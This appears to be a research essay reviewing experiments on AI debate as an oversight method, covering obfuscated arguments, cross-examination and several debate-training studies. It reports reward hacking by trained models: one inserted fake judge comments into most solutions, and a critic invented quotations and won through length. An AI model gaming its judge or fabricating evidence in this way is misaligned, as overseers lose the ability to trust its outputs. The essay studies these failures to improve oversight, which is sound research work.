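The OpenAI team first planned a statistical study. Two debaters would exchange statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would read the transcripts and choose an answer. The team would compare their accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing and judges who had read one explanation, which could be right or wrong.

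Barnes and colleagues gave up this plan, partly because the workers rushed. But even very smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate often couldn't tell who was right.

The team then set a target of more than 90% correct answers and gave the judge at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. If honest debaters have a systematic advantage, they should win nearly every time, so a small improvement over a baseline would not be enough to show this. The high target also made failures quick to spot. The team ran debates internally, looked for a way the dishonest side was winning, changed the rules to prevent it, and tried again.

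The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. Each question had to confuse an attentive judge but have one clear answer that the debaters understood well. Such questions were hard to find. The team dropped one about slinkies because videos showed what the spring does but none of the debaters could explain why. Other questions turned out to have a second defensible answer. The team later added a "question-definer", who explained what the problem meant without seeing the debate or knowing the answer.

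Barnes and Christiano got poor judgments from workers they recruited through Positly, so they introduced a screening test. They accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

Neither of the two published accounts gives an overall success rate. Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", but they do not compare debates with and without it. Their debaters were people, so they could only imitate saved copies by replaying earlier rounds or bringing in teammates. This method can show that a set of rules fails, since one convincing failure is enough, but it provides much weaker evidence that a rule works.

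### The physics argument trees

The main evidence that obfuscated arguments arise outside mathematics is a set of argument trees for false answers that Barnes and Christiano published in December 2020. The questions are about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaws except looking over every node. They could not tell which half contained the mistake at any of the early splits.

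In their partial trees for correct answers, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a final step to side with the honest debater. Small differences in confidence matter because they compound across claims. If an answer depends on 30 independent claims and the judge is 96% sure of each, the judge should be only 29% sure of the answer. At 99% per claim, this rises to 74%.

One reader asked whether the researchers had shown the false arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and the reply was "Not systematically". The claim that the flaws are hard to find therefore rests mainly on the judgment of people involved in the project. It is unclear whether a physicist new to the arguments would find a flaw quickly, or at all.

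According to the same reply, machine learning models may be suited to building obfuscated arguments, while people aren't naturally good at it. If someone repeated the work and human debaters failed to build convincing ones, models might still succeed.

### Lying and being wrong

A debater who defends a false answer may be lying or mistaken. With an obfuscated argument, the debater lies about the conclusion but can believe that each small step is probably true.

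Most experiments assign one debater the wrong answer and call it dishonest without checking what it believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first measured the debaters' beliefs. They asked four language models 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, five times each, and then reworded the questions. They dropped any question on which a model changed its position after the rewording, which left 145. The models then debated one another, sometimes defending their own position and sometimes the opposite one, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

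All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when another model compared individual arguments without knowing what the debater believed, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's own opinions could explain both results. When both sides spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same position on a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the judge tended to share the debaters' beliefs, as similarly trained models might, sincere debaters would win more often even without better arguments.

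The researchers asked a model the same question repeatedly, as in a consistency trap, but they did so before the debate and did not give the answers to the opponent. They also removed the questions that a model answered inconsistently, which are the ones where cross-examination would reveal the most. The experiment could not test obfuscated arguments either, because the questions had no agreed right answer, so no conclusion was known to be false.

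### Critics who can point to the error

Many early experiments with language models used QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages. As Shah and colleagues describe, the debaters see the whole passage and the judge sees only short verified quotations. The honest debater can often win by quoting the right line. These experiments test whether debate brings evidence the judge cannot see to the judge's attention, but either debater can find that evidence in the passage.

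Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, showed the judge everything. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the first model also defended its solution to the judge without a critic. The researchers tested five debater-judge pairs and scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

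| Debater | Judge | Task | Change when a critic took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant |

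The judges accepted fewer wrong solutions when the critic was better than they were at recognising such solutions and they checked the critic's claims. A useful critic could name an input that made the program fail, or a square in the puzzle that didn't fit the rule. Rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference.

An honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument has no such input to name. The two pairs that showed no benefit don't reproduce this situation either, because their critics were about as bad as the judges at telling whether a solution was wrong, while the honest debater already knows that the argument is wrong.

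Some experiments let the judge ask questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged debates between two copies of GPT-4o and could question either debater in each of three rounds. Elasky and colleagues tried letting the judge ask questions in a preliminary test, but dropped this after finding no significant effect on accuracy. In both experiments, the debater could adapt its answers to everything said so far in the debate. A saved copy of the debater, as used in cross-examination, can't do this, so these results provide little evidence about cross-examination.

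Ambiguous wording, the problem cross-examination was invented to solve, came up again in the 2026 experiment on little-known scientific developments. Carro and colleagues worried that the debaters, whose earlier training had encouraged truthfulness, would use vague language to drift towards the same position, so they told each debater to keep to one general line of argument. This made the debates clearer, but it also meant the experiment could not test whether questions would have made them clearer instead.

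The AI judges in that experiment had mixed results, unlike the human judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

### Training models to debate

All these experiments used existing models without training them further. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and training might produce tactics that a model never uses when researchers merely ask it to debate.

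In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a debate experiment on reward hacking in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to exploit mistakes in whatever scores its work. The same model played two roles, Alice and Bob, and training improved it in both at once. Alice solved a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticised her solution, and a weaker model judged whether her final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob received the rest.

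| What determined Alice's reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the weak judge and training with the correct answers. It also made the improvement last. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy soon peaked and then fell, although her rewards from the judge kept rising. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete.

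In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob learned to win almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, he routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. Under the rules for the human debates, the transcript recorded each cross-examination, so a debater could choose which answer to show but couldn't make one up. Adding verified quotations to the training game would be a simple first test of one part of cross-examination.

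*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* does not require Bob, who argues against Alice's solution, to be honest. Developers would keep only Alice's solution after training, so Bob may make the strongest case he can against it even when it is correct. This causes harm if his bluffs lead the judge to reward wrong solutions, or if the word limit stops him from explaining a subtle mistake.

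In another part of the study, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she made unexplained leaps and careless omissions, and sometimes revealed the plan in writing. As training continued, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly. This fits the idea that defending the truth is often easier than building a good false argument. But she could change her answer, and the instruction was only a prompt. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model whose own goal is to deceive, or about questions the model can't solve.

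When the researchers gave Bob the correct verdicts during training, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. This result is closer to the honest debater's difficulty with an obfuscated argument. The researchers suspect that Bob was slow because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy.

Bob could not question a saved copy of Alice. He also saw only her written solution, not her private reasoning, so the debaters did not share knowledge in the way Barnes had assumed. The researchers did not build solutions with flaws that neither debater could find, or measure how often such flaws arose.

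Two related studies, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes them, also did not address these questions. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating several replies and keeping the best one. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic in this way added little.

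### A test of prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate was designed for flaws that neither side can locate, so one might expect a test of it to include such flaws. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play prover and estimator, using reading questions from QuALITY. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct, and larger models checked the last subclaim against the passage.

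Neither the estimator nor the prover improved reliably. With the smallest model, at about one billion parameters, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and it hardly behaved differently from the original model. Models with three and eight billion parameters did not learn reliably either. The largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

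In a sample debate, the models were far from the situation the theory describes. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it was given the passage. The theory's guarantee for honest provers applies only if they can break a true claim into subclaims that support it.

Guan and Hou conclude that a model may not be able to learn from incentives that work in theory. They consider the failure structural, not just a result of small models. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because they also list model size, shallow debates and unreliable checking as limitations. They did not question saved copies, build arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, and they recommend testing for obfuscation only once training is stable.

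### Experiments that could detect the problem

No published experiment appears to have combined questions to saved copies with false arguments whose flaws the debaters could not locate.

| Experiment | Questions to saved copies | Flaws the debaters could not locate |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues, Barnes and Christiano, physics | Human substitutes only | Yes, in the researchers' own judgment |
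| Carro and colleagues, beliefs | No | No agreed right answers |
| Elasky and colleagues, programs and puzzles | No | Not tested |
| Carro and colleagues, scientific developments | No | Not tested |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, mathematics | No | Not tested |
| Guan and Hou, reading | No | Not tested |

The physics debates came closest, because their rules already included cross-examination when Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments. But neither account describes a trial in which a debater questioned its opponent about one of the published trees and then tried to find the flaw.

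Irving made a similar criticism in a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post he wrote with Brown-Cohen. Replying to Barnes, who had called for more experiments, he wrote that later studies had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that this had discouraged detailed work on it. He hoped to see more experiments with people and more datasets for probing obfuscated arguments.

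Barnes agreed, and asked for well-trained judges who know more about the subject and engage deeply with each debate. She wanted researchers to test whether judges very reliably reached the right answer, as she had in her own experiments. Testing only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

In the experiment on scientific developments, human judges' accuracy improved significantly, but only to 57.6%, far below the old target of 90%. When judges are wrong that often about short debates, researchers would struggle to tell whether a hidden flaw misled the judges or the judges misunderstood the arguments.

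In reply to Barnes, Jacob Pfau suggested a dataset of questions about whether a textbook's proof uses a particular theorem. The debaters would see the proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the judge couldn't settle the question by checking the logic. The honest debater would have to explain which proof is more natural or standard. The dataset would test how often honest debaters can find sturdy arguments, although Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

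Researchers could also use *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions with marked errors, to check whether a debater had found a real flaw or had only persuaded the judge. To test obfuscated arguments, they would have to select errors that the debaters couldn't find even when given the correct final answer.

Restoring a saved copy is easy with language models, and the experiment might not need many debates. Suppose each false argument has ten levels of two-way splits and one false step at the bottom. An honest debater who guesses at each split would reach the false step about once in 1,024 attempts. If cross-examination raised its success rate to 10%, 50 debates would have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one success, compared with about 5% for guessing. Most of the work would go into writing the arguments and making sure that the debaters couldn't find the flaws without asking.
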